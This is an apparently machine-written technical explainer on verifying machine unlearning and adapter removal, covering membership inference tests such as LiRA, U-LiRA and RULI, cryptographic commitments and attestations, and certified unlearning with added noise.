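# Verifying that data or an adapter was removed from an AI model: membership inference tests and attestation certificates

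## What counts as removing data or an adapter from a model

Machine unlearning is the removal of some training data's influence from an AI model after training. It is needed when a person uses a legal right to erasure, when a publisher disputes the use of its texts, or when a company finds that a contract did not allow it to train on certain records. Recovery is a related task in which the owner returns a model to an earlier state after an unwanted change, for example by removing a harmful adapter.

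The provider holds the model and carries out the removal. The verifier checks it, and may be the person the data came from, an outside auditor or a regulator. The verifier's evidence consists of statistical tests of how the model behaves and certificates about what the provider did to it. How useful each is depends on what the provider means by "removed", a word people use in several senses.

### Why deleting a file does not change the model

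A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training starts from random values and runs through the data in small batches. After each batch the training program shifts every weight slightly, in the direction that lowers the model's error (its "loss") on that batch. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, write the finished model as a sum:

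θ = θ_initial + Σ_e Σ_d Δ_{e,d}

Here θ is the weights, e indexes the passes through the dataset, d indexes the records, and Δ_{e,d} is the shift that record d caused in pass e. The result contains the shifts but not the records, so none of these terms changes if the provider deletes the training file.

Based on the formula, one remedy is to log the shifts and later subtract those that belong to the unwanted record. Researchers have tried this method, called amnesiac unlearning, and it works only approximately. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and a training rule that moves the weight halfway towards each record's value in turn. Record A has the value 10 and record B has the value 2. Training on A moves the weight to 5, and training on B then moves it to 3.5, a shift of −1.5. Subtracting A's shift of 5 from 3.5 leaves −1.5, but a model trained on B alone would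 have a weight of 1. The subtraction gives the wrong weight because B's shift depended on where A had left the weight.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes four obstacles to removing data. One is this dependence of each update on all earlier ones. Another is that nobody has a practical way to measure how one record affected the weights of a deep network. Training is also random, because the program shuffles the batches and parallel processors finish in unpredictable order. Finally, many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well, which makes it hard to connect any one of them to a particular record.

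The same work illustrates the consequence with an example. A provider trains model M_A, then continues training with one extra record and gets M_B. No known function converts M_B back to M_A, so the provider can recover M_A only from a saved copy. Without one, the safe option is to retrain from scratch without the record, which produces a third model, M_C. The record has no influence on M_C, but M_C's weights still differ from those of M_A.

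### The retrained reference

M_C is the model that matters for deletion. The forget set contains the records to be removed, and the retain set contains the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained with the same procedure on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this reference as the standard for judging deletion of training data, as does most of the literature.

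Because training is random, retraining twice gives two different models. Deletion therefore has to be judged by comparing the distribution of models it might produce with the distribution that retraining might produce. Exact unlearning means that these two distributions are identical. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition, but it requires repeating all of the training. Bourtoule and colleagues found a faster method, which has to be set up before training. They split the data into separate shards, train one small model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. After a deletion request, they retrain only the model whose shard held the record, starting from a checkpoint saved before the record came in. With 20 shards, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house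 numbers, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On the much harder ImageNet image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the true label is among the top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about 2 points.

Approximate unlearning edits the existing model to bring it close to the retrained reference. "Close" needs a definition, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the common one, which comes from the privacy literature. Let X be the model after deletion and Y the retrained model. For every set S of possible models, the following must hold:

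Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

and the same with X and Y exchanged. The parameter ε limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that has a 20% chance under retraining has a chance of between about 18% and 22% after deletion. With ε = 3 the permitted ratio is about 20, so an outcome with a 2% chance under retraining could have a 40% chance after deletion, and the method would still satisfy the definition. A promise of (ε, δ)-closeness therefore means little until one sees the numbers. An algorithm that comes with a proof of such closeness performs certified unlearning. Many of the methods in use for large language models have no such proof, and their designers judge them by experiment.

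A model retrained without the deleted data can serve as a reference for comparing weights bit by bit only if the provider has fixed all the other details that affect the training result. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, points out that these include the order and grouping of the records, the random seeds, the learning-rate schedule and even the order in which the processor adds numbers. If the provider removes some records and packs the rest into new batches, it has changed more about the training than which records are included.

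A model may still do well on data that has been removed from it, though people often expect it to fail. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) notes that the reference model, retrained without the forget set, may answer many forget-set questions correctly because it has learned the same thing from similar records in the retain set. If one ordinary photograph of a cat is removed from thousands, the retrained model will still recognise the cat. But if the removed photograph showed a cat mislabelled "chair", the retrained model will no longer answer "chair". Removal only has to undo the forget set's own effect on the model. The paper proposes calling this "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the larger task of removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples not listed in the forget set.

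Yoon and colleagues use the terms the opposite way, reserving "unlearning" for deletion of a listed dataset, but they give a similar warning. A model trained to refuse every question about an author can score perfectly on a test that counts wrong answers, even though a model retrained without the data would get some of them partly right. Rewording the question or training the model a little further often brings the suppressed material back. Conversely, a model trained without permission on somebody's mathematical reasoning may later fail on those exact problems but keep a general skill it learned from them, in which case the data still influences the model.

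### Adapters and recovery

Recovery has a different target. The state the provider wants to reach did once exist, and if a copy survives, the verifier can compare the recovered model with it directly. Adapters are the most convenient case. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The most common design comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, and replaces a weight matrix by

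W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is a matrix of the original model, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training leaves W₀ frozen and changes only A and B. The model then computes with W. BA is usually multiplied by a scaling factor, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the formula as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where the user chooses α to set the strength of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the original matrix has about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

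If the provider has kept A and B in a separate file, it can remove the adapter by no longer adding BA, which restores W₀ exactly. Removal is harder if the provider has merged the adapter by storing only the sum of W₀ and BA. Removing an adapter also removes everything its training data contributed, both wanted and unwanted, but does not remove the influence of data used to train W₀. Removing the adapter therefore satisfies a request to delete a record only if that record affected the model solely through the adapter.

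### Four claims behind "it was removed"

A provider who announces a removal may be making any of four claims. Xu and colleagues draw similar lines between deleting a source record, changing a model's parameters and clearing a target from a whole system. The four are:

1. **Storage.** The record, or the adapter file, is gone from the place where the provider kept it.
2. **Weights.** Its influence is gone from the weights of some particular model, either exactly or within a stated distance of the reference.
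3. **Service.** The system that users reach now runs that model.
4. **Copies.** No old version survives that still has the influence, whether as a backup, a checkpoint, a model derived from the old one or a download on somebody else's machine.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Deleting data from storage does not change the weights, as the sum of shifts showed. A provider can also retrain perfectly but forget to delete the source file. Abdullah X therefore defines the absence of the rows from storage and the exactness of the resulting weights as two separate properties. The service may also still run the old model after a correct new one is ready. The claim about copies is the hardest, because it covers everything the provider has and often things the provider does not control. Xu and colleagues observe that a modern assistant can also hold the same information in search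 indexes, caches and long-term memories, so it may still reach the user even if the weights are clean. They add that an outside party's acknowledgement of a deletion request does not verify that it deleted anything.

### Membership inference tests

Most statistical evidence addresses the claim about weights, and most of it uses membership inference. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define this as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to choose between a record from the training data (a member) and a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The other player sees the record, may query the model, and has to say whether the record is a member. In practice, a test computes a score for the record and classifies the record as a member if the score is above a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the negative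 of the model's loss on the record, which works because training lowers the loss on the records it uses.

The invented scores below show how such a test works. Records A to D, the forget set, were in the training data, and records E to H never were. The scores of E to H stay the same after the deletion, a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short.

| Record | In the original training data? | Score before deletion | Score after deletion |
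|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | yes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | yes | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| D | yes | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| E | no | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| G | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| H | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.65, the test flags three of the four members (A, B and C) before deletion, a true positive rate of 75%. It also wrongly flags one of the four non-members (E), a false positive rate of 25%. A threshold of 0.78 would lower the false positive rate to zero and the true positive rate to 50%. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. Before deletion, A and B each score above all four non-members, C above three and D above two. The member therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.81. After deletion, the former members score above 3, 1, 2 and 2 non-members,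 which is 8 of 16 pairs. The AUC is then 0.5, no better than chance.

An AUC far below 0.5 is also a bad result. If the deletion had pushed the scores of A to D close to zero, the AUC would be 0, and anyone could identify the deleted records by their low scores. There would be no reason to expect such low scores from a retrained model. An AUC of 0.5 is the right target only if the non-members resemble the forget set in everything but membership, so a careful evaluation also runs the test on a retrained reference model and compares the two results.

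An average score can hide how reliably a membership inference test identifies individual members. When Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss test on an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should have been most reliable. A test that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses at the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, even though it reveals for certain that those members' records were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their own stronger test compares the model's loss on a record with the losses of other models trained with and without that record.

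*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied a strong membership inference test to language models of up to a billion parameters and reported AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings. If a test can barely detect records before deletion, its failure to detect them afterwards is weak evidence that anything was removed. A verifier should always ask for the test scores from both before and after deletion.

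### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Certificates draw on three cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file into a short value called a digest. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies functions for which any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest. Finding two different files with the same digest is computationally infeasible, so weight files with matching digests can for practical purposes be treated as identical. But nearly identical models have unrelated digests, so a hash can confirm that a model was recovered exactly but can't show whether an approximate deletion came close.

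A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. Crépeau's *Commitment* gives the two requirements: the sender cannot change the value later, and the receiver learns nothing about it until the sender opens the commitment. A provider can commit to a dataset or a set of weights now and answer questions about it later.

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. The signature does not establish whether the signed statement is true.

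### Three things called a certificate

The word "certificate" causes confusion in this field because writers use it for three technical things that have little in common, as well as for an ordinary signed letter in which a company declares that it has deleted something.

A statistical guarantee is a theorem that an algorithm's output is (ε, δ)-close to that of retraining for any dataset and forget set that meet certain conditions. The theorem covers every correct run of the algorithm, but it does not establish that the provider ran the algorithm on the right model with the right settings.

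To prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed program, the provider publishes commitments to the data and the weights, together with a short string that lets a verifier check that the program produced the new weights from the committed inputs. Eisenhofer and colleagues use proofs called SNARKs, which a verifier can check much faster than by repeating the computation. The security of SNARKs assumes that a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. A proof that also reveals nothing about the data beyond the truth of the statement is a zero-knowledge proof. These proofs show that the program ran as agreed, but a theorem or an experiment must show that it removes the data's influence.

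A hardware-signed attestation also concerns a particular computation, but it relies on trust in a chip. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can issue a signed report of which code it has loaded. In the RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the appraisal to decide whether to trust the attester. Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but it can't be trusted if someone breaks the hardware's security. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) caution in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that a report that the right code was loaded does not guarantee that it ran to the end without interference.

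All three are relevant mainly to the claim about weights. An attestation can also support the claim about the service if the attested program is the one that answers users. None of them can settle the claim about copies, because a certificate about one computation cannot show that no old file remains on a disk the computation didn't use.

### The mistaken and the dishonest provider

The value of this evidence depends on what one suspects. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider. Such a provider can still fail because the code has a bug, a duplicate of the record stays in the retain set, or the chosen method is too weak. A membership inference test works well in this case because the provider wants to know the answer, runs the test fairly and fixes any problems it finds.

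Eisenhofer and colleagues assume instead that the provider may skip the deletion, because retraining costs money and the model may perform worse without the data. With such a provider, the same test is much weaker evidence of deletion. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, warn that providers may present only the favourable results. Nguyen and colleagues add that a provider can fabricate results without having run the unlearning algorithm. A provider could also test one model and serve another. A verifier who runs the test independently on the live service gets stronger evidence, but a provider who can guess which records the verifier will try can block the answers to only those queries. A statistical guarantee does not help either, because a theorem about an algorithm is not evidence that the provider used it.

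Cryptographic proofs and attestations exist for this second situation, but they have the opposite weakness. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish correctness (whether the provider carried out the procedure exactly as prescribed) from completeness (whether the influence is gone). A flawless proof that a provider ran a poor deletion method shows correctness but not completeness. A verifier who suspects both error and deceit needs evidence that the procedure works and that the provider ran it.

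## Testing deletion one example at a time in image classifiers

The strictest tests of deletion methods come from research on image classifiers, which are small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Older tests mostly applied one rule to every photograph in the forget set. Newer tests build a separate rule for each photograph and have found traces of deleted data in models that passed the older tests.

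### The likelihood-ratio test

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts LiRA, the likelihood-ratio test that Carlini and colleagues built for ordinary models, into a test called U-LiRA. U-LiRA tests whether a model trained on a record and then unlearned it, or never trained on it. After exact unlearning, nobody could distinguish the two cases better than by guessing.

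The tester first has to learn what each history looks like for this particular record. For that it trains shadow models, which are stand-ins for the audited model whose history the tester knows. The procedure is:

1. Train many models on datasets that include the record, and run the deletion method on each of them to unlearn it.
2. Train a second group of models on the same datasets without the record.
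3. Show the record to every model, take the probability p that the model gives to the correct label, and convert it to a score s = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the first group and another to the scores of the second.
5. Compute the same score for the audited model, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The comparison in the last step is the likelihood ratio:

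LR = N(s; μ_u, σ_u²) / N(s; μ_r, σ_r²)

N(s; μ, σ²) is the height at s of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The subscript u marks the models that unlearned the record, and r marks those retrained without it. A ratio above 1 favours the first history.

Suppose the unlearned models have a mean score of 3 for some photograph, the retrained models have a mean of 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The audited model gives the photograph a score of 2.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 94% for the correct label. That score is 0.2 from the first mean and 1.8 from the second, so the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.02) / e^(−1.62) = e^1.6, or about 5. If the model was equally likely beforehand to have been unlearned or retrained, there is now an 83% chance that it once trained on the photograph.

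An easier photograph might have means of 5 and 3, because even models not trained on it classify it with confidence. The same score of 2.8 then gives a ratio of about 0.09, which favours the second history by 11 to 1. A test with a single threshold gives both photographs the same result, so it will probably be wrong about one of them. These older tests, known as population tests, may use a threshold on the loss or a small classifier trained on many records at once, but neither method accounts for what score is normal for a given record.

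### Why averages mislead

The AUC can obscure how exposed some records are just as much as a result at a single threshold can. If a test identifies 10% of the deleted records with certainty and guesses about the rest, its AUC is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, even though the identified records have no protection.

Another test could reach the same AUC because every deleted record scores slightly too high. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it detects only about 1.6% of deleted records at a false positive rate of 1%, while the first test detects almost 11%.

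### Re-testing published methods

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, so each photograph was in the training data of about 128 models. They then ran a deletion method 40 times on each model, each time with a different forget set of 200 photographs from one class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half as shadow models and audited the other half.

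For comparison, they used the strongest population test they could find. It trains a simple classifier on half of the forget set and an equal number of unseen photographs, then applies the classifier to the other half. It has one advantage over U-LiRA because it learns from the outputs of the model being audited.

Before any deletion, the population test and U-LiRA were both right more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two best deletion methods were SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while holding its other predictions in place, and a sparsity method, which trains further on the retain set while driving many weights towards zero. After deletion with either method, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 70%, but the older population test's fell below 60%, so someone using only that test would have concluded that the data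 was almost gone.

The results also varied between individual photographs, and every method made some of the deleted ones easier to identify than before. SCRUB and the sparsity method also increased the exposure of more than half of the photographs in the retain set, whose owners had not asked for deletion. For NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the share was nearly 70%. This may be because many deletion methods train further on the retain set, which gives the model another chance to memorise it.

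Hayes and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the choice of when to stop unlearning. SCRUB, for example, stops when the model's average accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar unseen data. But unlearning takes longer for some photographs than others, so at any stopping point the method has gone too far with some, leaving them with suspiciously low scores, and not far enough with others.

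U-LiRA is noisy, so its verdict on one record in one model can easily be wrong. For one photograph, the experimenters made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training batches, and in ten of them U-LiRA wrongly classified the photograph as never seen. U-LiRA also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In a constructed example where the unlearned scores formed two separate humps, it was right only 58% of the time, while a version that fitted a flexible curve was right almost 80% of the time. According to the paper, anyone can give a model's outputs this two-humped shape without retraining it, so a provider who knows which test is coming could prepare for it.

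The methods in that experiment date from 2023 or earlier and its figures are dated, but the gap between average and individual results persists in newer work. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that treats confident and borderline photographs differently. After it deleted 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 82.25% of them and 82.08% of unseen ones, a difference of 0.17 points. The difference for a retrained model was 0.63 points, so by this measure the method did better than retraining. Under U-LiRA, however, its AUC was 0.749. This was the lowest, and so the best, of the approximate methods compared, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still falls short of retraining.

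Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, compared U-LiRA with an aggregate test. The aggregate test showed less leakage than U-LiRA did in 48 of 54 cases on CIFAR-10 and in 53 of 54 on CIFAR-100. Sometimes accuracy alone was enough to expose a failure. When they deleted individual CIFAR-100 photographs from a ResNet-18, a model retrained without them classified 70% of the deleted photographs correctly, while models treated with the seven approximate methods classified between 85% and 99% correctly. The two methods that came closest to 70% also reduced accuracy on unseen photographs by about 12 points.

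### Hiding a record and matching retraining

U-LiRA compares the audited model with retrained models. That is a slightly odd comparison for a photograph the audited model never saw, because the audited model has still been through a deletion, of other records, and this can shift its scores on everything. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found that the shift is often large. Their test, RULI, therefore splits the question in two and computes a separate ratio for each part:

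privacy ratio = p(score | unlearned) / p(score | held out)

efficacy ratio = p(score | unlearned) / p(score | retrained)

"Held out" describes a model that never trained on the record but did unlearn other records. The privacy ratio measures whether an outsider who can query only the final model could tell a deleted record from one it never trained on. The efficacy ratio measures whether the deleted record's score resembles the one a retrained model would give. To test this, the evaluator compares the unlearned model's scores for deleted records with a retrained model's scores for never-used records. An outsider has no retrained model, so only the provider, or someone with the provider's data, can measure efficacy.

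RULI also replaces the bell curves with flexible ones. Most records are hard to detect even before deletion, so testing a random sample makes any deletion method look good. Naderloui and colleagues therefore first ran the original LiRA to find photographs that the model had memorised strongly, then built a test set from 600 of these "vulnerable" photographs and 600 that were hard to detect. They trained 90 shadow models, rotating the photographs so that each had about 30 models for each history.

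The choice of photographs turned out to matter more than the choice of test. These are the privacy results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, with the experimenters' own reimplementation of U-LiRA:

| Test | Photographs tested | Accuracy | True positive rate at 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | random, from one class | 53.75% | 1.13% |
| RULI | random, from one class | 53.32% | 1.7% |
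| U-LiRA | vulnerable | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | vulnerable | 65.5% | 11.8% |

The figure in the first row is far below the 70% that Hayes and colleagues reported for SCRUB with the same kind of forget set. Differences between the models probably account for part of this gap. Theirs reached only 73% accuracy on unseen photographs, while the RULI shadow models reached at least 88%, and a model that generalises better usually performs more similarly on data it was trained on and data it wasn't. A leakage figure measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how the same deletion method would perform on another.

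The sparsity method shows why the two ratios need to be separate. On vulnerable photographs, RULI's privacy test was right only 54.4% of the time, with a true positive rate of 1.4% at a 1% false positive rate, which suggests that the method hides deleted records well. But the efficacy test was right 81.1% of the time, with a true positive rate of 23.3%, so the model was plainly different from a retrained one. The method may be enough for someone who wants nobody to learn that their photograph was in the dataset, but these results do not support a claim that the model is equivalent to one trained without the photograph.

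Some of the difference came from reduced accuracy on other people's data. A retrained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of the vulnerable photographs in the retain set. After approximate deletion the average was 65%, and after the sparsity method it was 45%, although overall accuracy on the retain set stayed at 94% or higher.

Accuracy on the forget set was again a poor guide to leakage. GA+ raises the loss on the forget set and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Both GA+ and SCRUB came within 8 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted photographs. In the run Naderloui and colleagues used for this comparison, the test identified 8.5% of the vulnerable photographs after SCRUB and 22.75% after GA+, at a false positive rate of 1%.

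Naderloui and colleagues obtained similar findings with a larger kind of image model, a vision transformer they fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, which has more classes. RULI detected 10.9% of the vulnerable photographs that SCRUB had deleted, while a population test detected 1%. The contrast was similar in two small language models.

### A score on which retraining is perfect

A per-record test gives a more precise result, but that result still has to be converted into a score for the deletion method. The obvious score is the attack's raw accuracy or AUC, with lower values counting as better deletion. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, object that retraining without the deleted data does not always get the best score, even though successful deletion is defined as matching its result.

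Membership inference attacks have biases. If the forget set contains more easy photographs than the comparison set, an attack that treats confident predictions as a sign of membership will flag more of the forget set, even on a model that never saw any of it. In one experiment, the attack's AUC was 0.521 on a model retrained without the forget set and 0.512 after SalUn, a method that uses random labels to retrain the weights most relevant to the forget set. Judged by raw AUC, SalUn would appear to delete the data more thoroughly than retraining without it.

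Their remedy is a game like those cryptographers use to define security. A dataset is divided at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two of equal size. The provider trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the resulting model and some records, either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and must say which. The difference between how often it answers "forget set" in the two cases is averaged over every possible division of the data, and the absolute value of that average is the adversary's advantage. Unlearning quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best adversary.

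Averaging over all divisions removes the bias. Each division has a counterpart in which the forget and test sets are swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so it is the same in both, and the swap cancels any advantage the adversary gets from the peculiarities of some photographs. Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining, so retraining always gets a quality of 1.

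Training a model for every division is infeasible, but two divisions are enough to keep the average at zero for a retrained model if the second is the first with the forget and test sets swapped. Suppose an attack on a retrained model flags 70% of set A and 40% of set B. With A as the forget set, the difference between the forget and test rates is 0.3. After the swap it is −0.3, so the average is zero. Now suppose the provider uses an approximate method, and the attack flags an extra 10% of whichever is the forget set. The differences are 0.4 and −0.2, the average is 0.1, and the quality is 0.9. Tu and colleagues prove that if the two divisions were chosen at random instead, then under mild conditions some adversary would have the maximum advantage of 1 even against retraining.

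They also connect the score to certified unlearning. If a method is (ε, δ)-close to retraining, no adversary can have an advantage above

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1))

For ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ this is about 0.1, so the quality is at least 0.9. The bound weakens quickly, and above ε ≈ 1.1 it exceeds 1, which no advantage can do anyway. The experiments that accompany the theorem used ε values of 50, 150 and 600. They show quality falling as ε rises, as one would expect, but at these values the bound itself rules nothing out. (Working backwards from test results to a bound on ε is a separate task.)

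The theorem about retraining holds for every adversary, but a measured score reflects only the attacks an evaluator has run. Tu and colleagues used four existing attacks, none of them a per-record likelihood-ratio test. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, retraining scored 0.993. Leaving the model unchanged still scored 0.587, because these attacks miss many records that are still fully in the model. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean that the provider deleted nothing, and a high score is only as convincing as the strongest attack used to measure it. The swap and the per-record tests solve different problems, and an evaluator could use a likelihood-ratio test as the adversary in the game.

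### What the tests cost and who can run them

Training the shadow models takes the most computation in a per-record test. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, report that the full version of LiRA usually uses 512 of them, which takes about 4.8 hours on one graphics processor for each CIFAR-10 photograph. Testers can reduce the computation per photograph by training each model on a random half of the data, as Hayes and colleagues did, and using the same models for every photograph. U-LiRA also requires thousands of deletion runs. For a test of 1,200 photographs with 30 unlearned shadow models each, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model and RULI 36 times as much, though their own CIFAR experiments used 90 shadow models.

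Some researchers have reduced the computation by training fewer shadow models. Gu and colleagues train two, one with the record and one without, and estimate the curves from many flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the photograph. They report comparable accuracy in 88.3% less time, a little over half an hour per photograph. But the copies don't capture how much the score varies from one training run to the next, and the experiment with reordered batches showed that this variation can be large. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests the deletion of a whole class with three unlearned and three retrained shadow models. The attack was right between 68% and 98% of the time, depending on the method. That is enough to show that deletion failed, but with only six models, results close to 50% would have been weak evidence that it had succeeded.

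*Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) does not use shadow models, on the grounds that simple tests usually rank deletion methods in the same order as U-LiRA. Hayes and colleagues observed a similar order in their own results. Simple tests are therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher who wants to know whether a new method improves on an old one. They are less useful to a verifier, who needs to know whether the data is gone, because a ranking shows only which methods remove more of it than others.

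Besides money, building faithful shadow models takes knowledge of the training procedure and the deletion method, and data like the provider's. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes that tests designed for evaluation typically assume a powerful attacker who knows a great deal about the model and often has access to its weights. The provider has all of this and could share it with an outside auditor, but a person who has asked for one photograph to be removed has almost none of it. Naderloui and colleagues note that for large language models the computation alone may be impractical.

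A provider that has the compute to retrain dozens of shadow models to test a single deletion could instead retrain the real model once, which would delete the data exactly. The tests make more economic sense when the provider uses them to try out a deletion method on small models in advance, then relies on that method for later requests. The results of Tu and colleagues support this approach to some extent, because their ranking of methods stayed the same across dataset sizes and model designs. But a good result does not always carry over to another set-up. In Tu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, was the best approximate method, with a quality of 0.888. When Vahedifar and colleagues used the same method to delete individual CIFAR-10 photographs from a ResNet-18, the model still classified 100% of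 them correctly, as it had before the deletion, while a retrained model classified 92% correctly.

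## Auditing a mathematical guarantee of deletion

The tests on image classifiers measure how well particular attacks work against a model after deletion. Certified unlearning instead relies on a proof that limits how well any possible attack can work. The proof holds only under its assumptions, so an auditor may want to test whether a real implementation meets the guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

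Certified unlearning uses the (ε, δ) definition of closeness given earlier. After deletion, the probability that the model has any given property is at most e^ε times the probability for a reference model that never used the forget set, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. The proof has to cover every dataset and forget set that meet its conditions.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares the model after deletion with a reference model that was retrained without the forget set and then put through the deletion algorithm with nothing to delete. The more obvious reference would be the retrained model alone. Nobody has to build the reference model, because it is used only in the proof. But deletion adds noise, and the reference model has the same noise, so a certified model can be much less accurate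 than an ordinary retrained one. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) gives an extreme example in which training and deletion both output random weights from the same normal distribution, which satisfies the definition perfectly but produces a useless model.

### How noise buys the guarantee

The definition comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), who explain in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* why bringing the weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough. In a simple linear model, for example, one record might affect only one weight, which is exactly zero if the record is absent. A deletion method that shrinks this weight from 5 to 0.001 comes very close to retraining, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was in the training data.

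Random noise can hide the difference. If the unlearned and retrained weights are at most a distance Δ apart, it is enough to add bell-curve noise to every weight with standard deviation

σ = (Δ / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

for ε up to 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ, so the example needs noise of about 0.005. A weight of 0.001 could then easily have come from a model that never saw the record. Halving ε doubles the noise.

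The hard part of the proof is finding a reliable value for Δ. Guo and colleagues did this for linear models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. The penalty they add on large weights gives the loss a single lowest point, and training takes the model there. Deleting a record moves that point slightly, and a calculation called a Newton step uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move the model close to the new one. The remaining error has a provable limit, and random noise that the provider added to the loss during training hides that error.

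Each deletion uses up part of a fixed error budget, and the provider has to retrain the model when the budget runs out. Deleting unusual records uses more of it. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s used the most. Guo and colleagues could support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining on a million photographs of scenes, using image features from a separate public network. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

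### Guarantees for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many low points, so there is no single bottom to aim for. Model clipping, one of the methods Koloskova and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by making Δ small by force. The provider first adds noise to the trained weights and then repeats three operations:

1. Take an ordinary training step on the retain set.
2. Treat all the weights as one long vector and, if its length exceeds a fixed radius C, shrink it to length C.
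3. Add fresh noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.

After the shrinking step, any two models are at most 2C apart, whatever data they trained on, so the proof needs no assumption about the shape of the loss function. Each round multiplies δ by a factor below 1 that depends on ε and on the ratio of C to σ. For ε = 1 and σ = C, the factor is about 0.51, so 18 rounds bring δ from 1 to below 0.00001. The provider then trains on the retain set without noise to repair the model. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because the training does not use the forget set.

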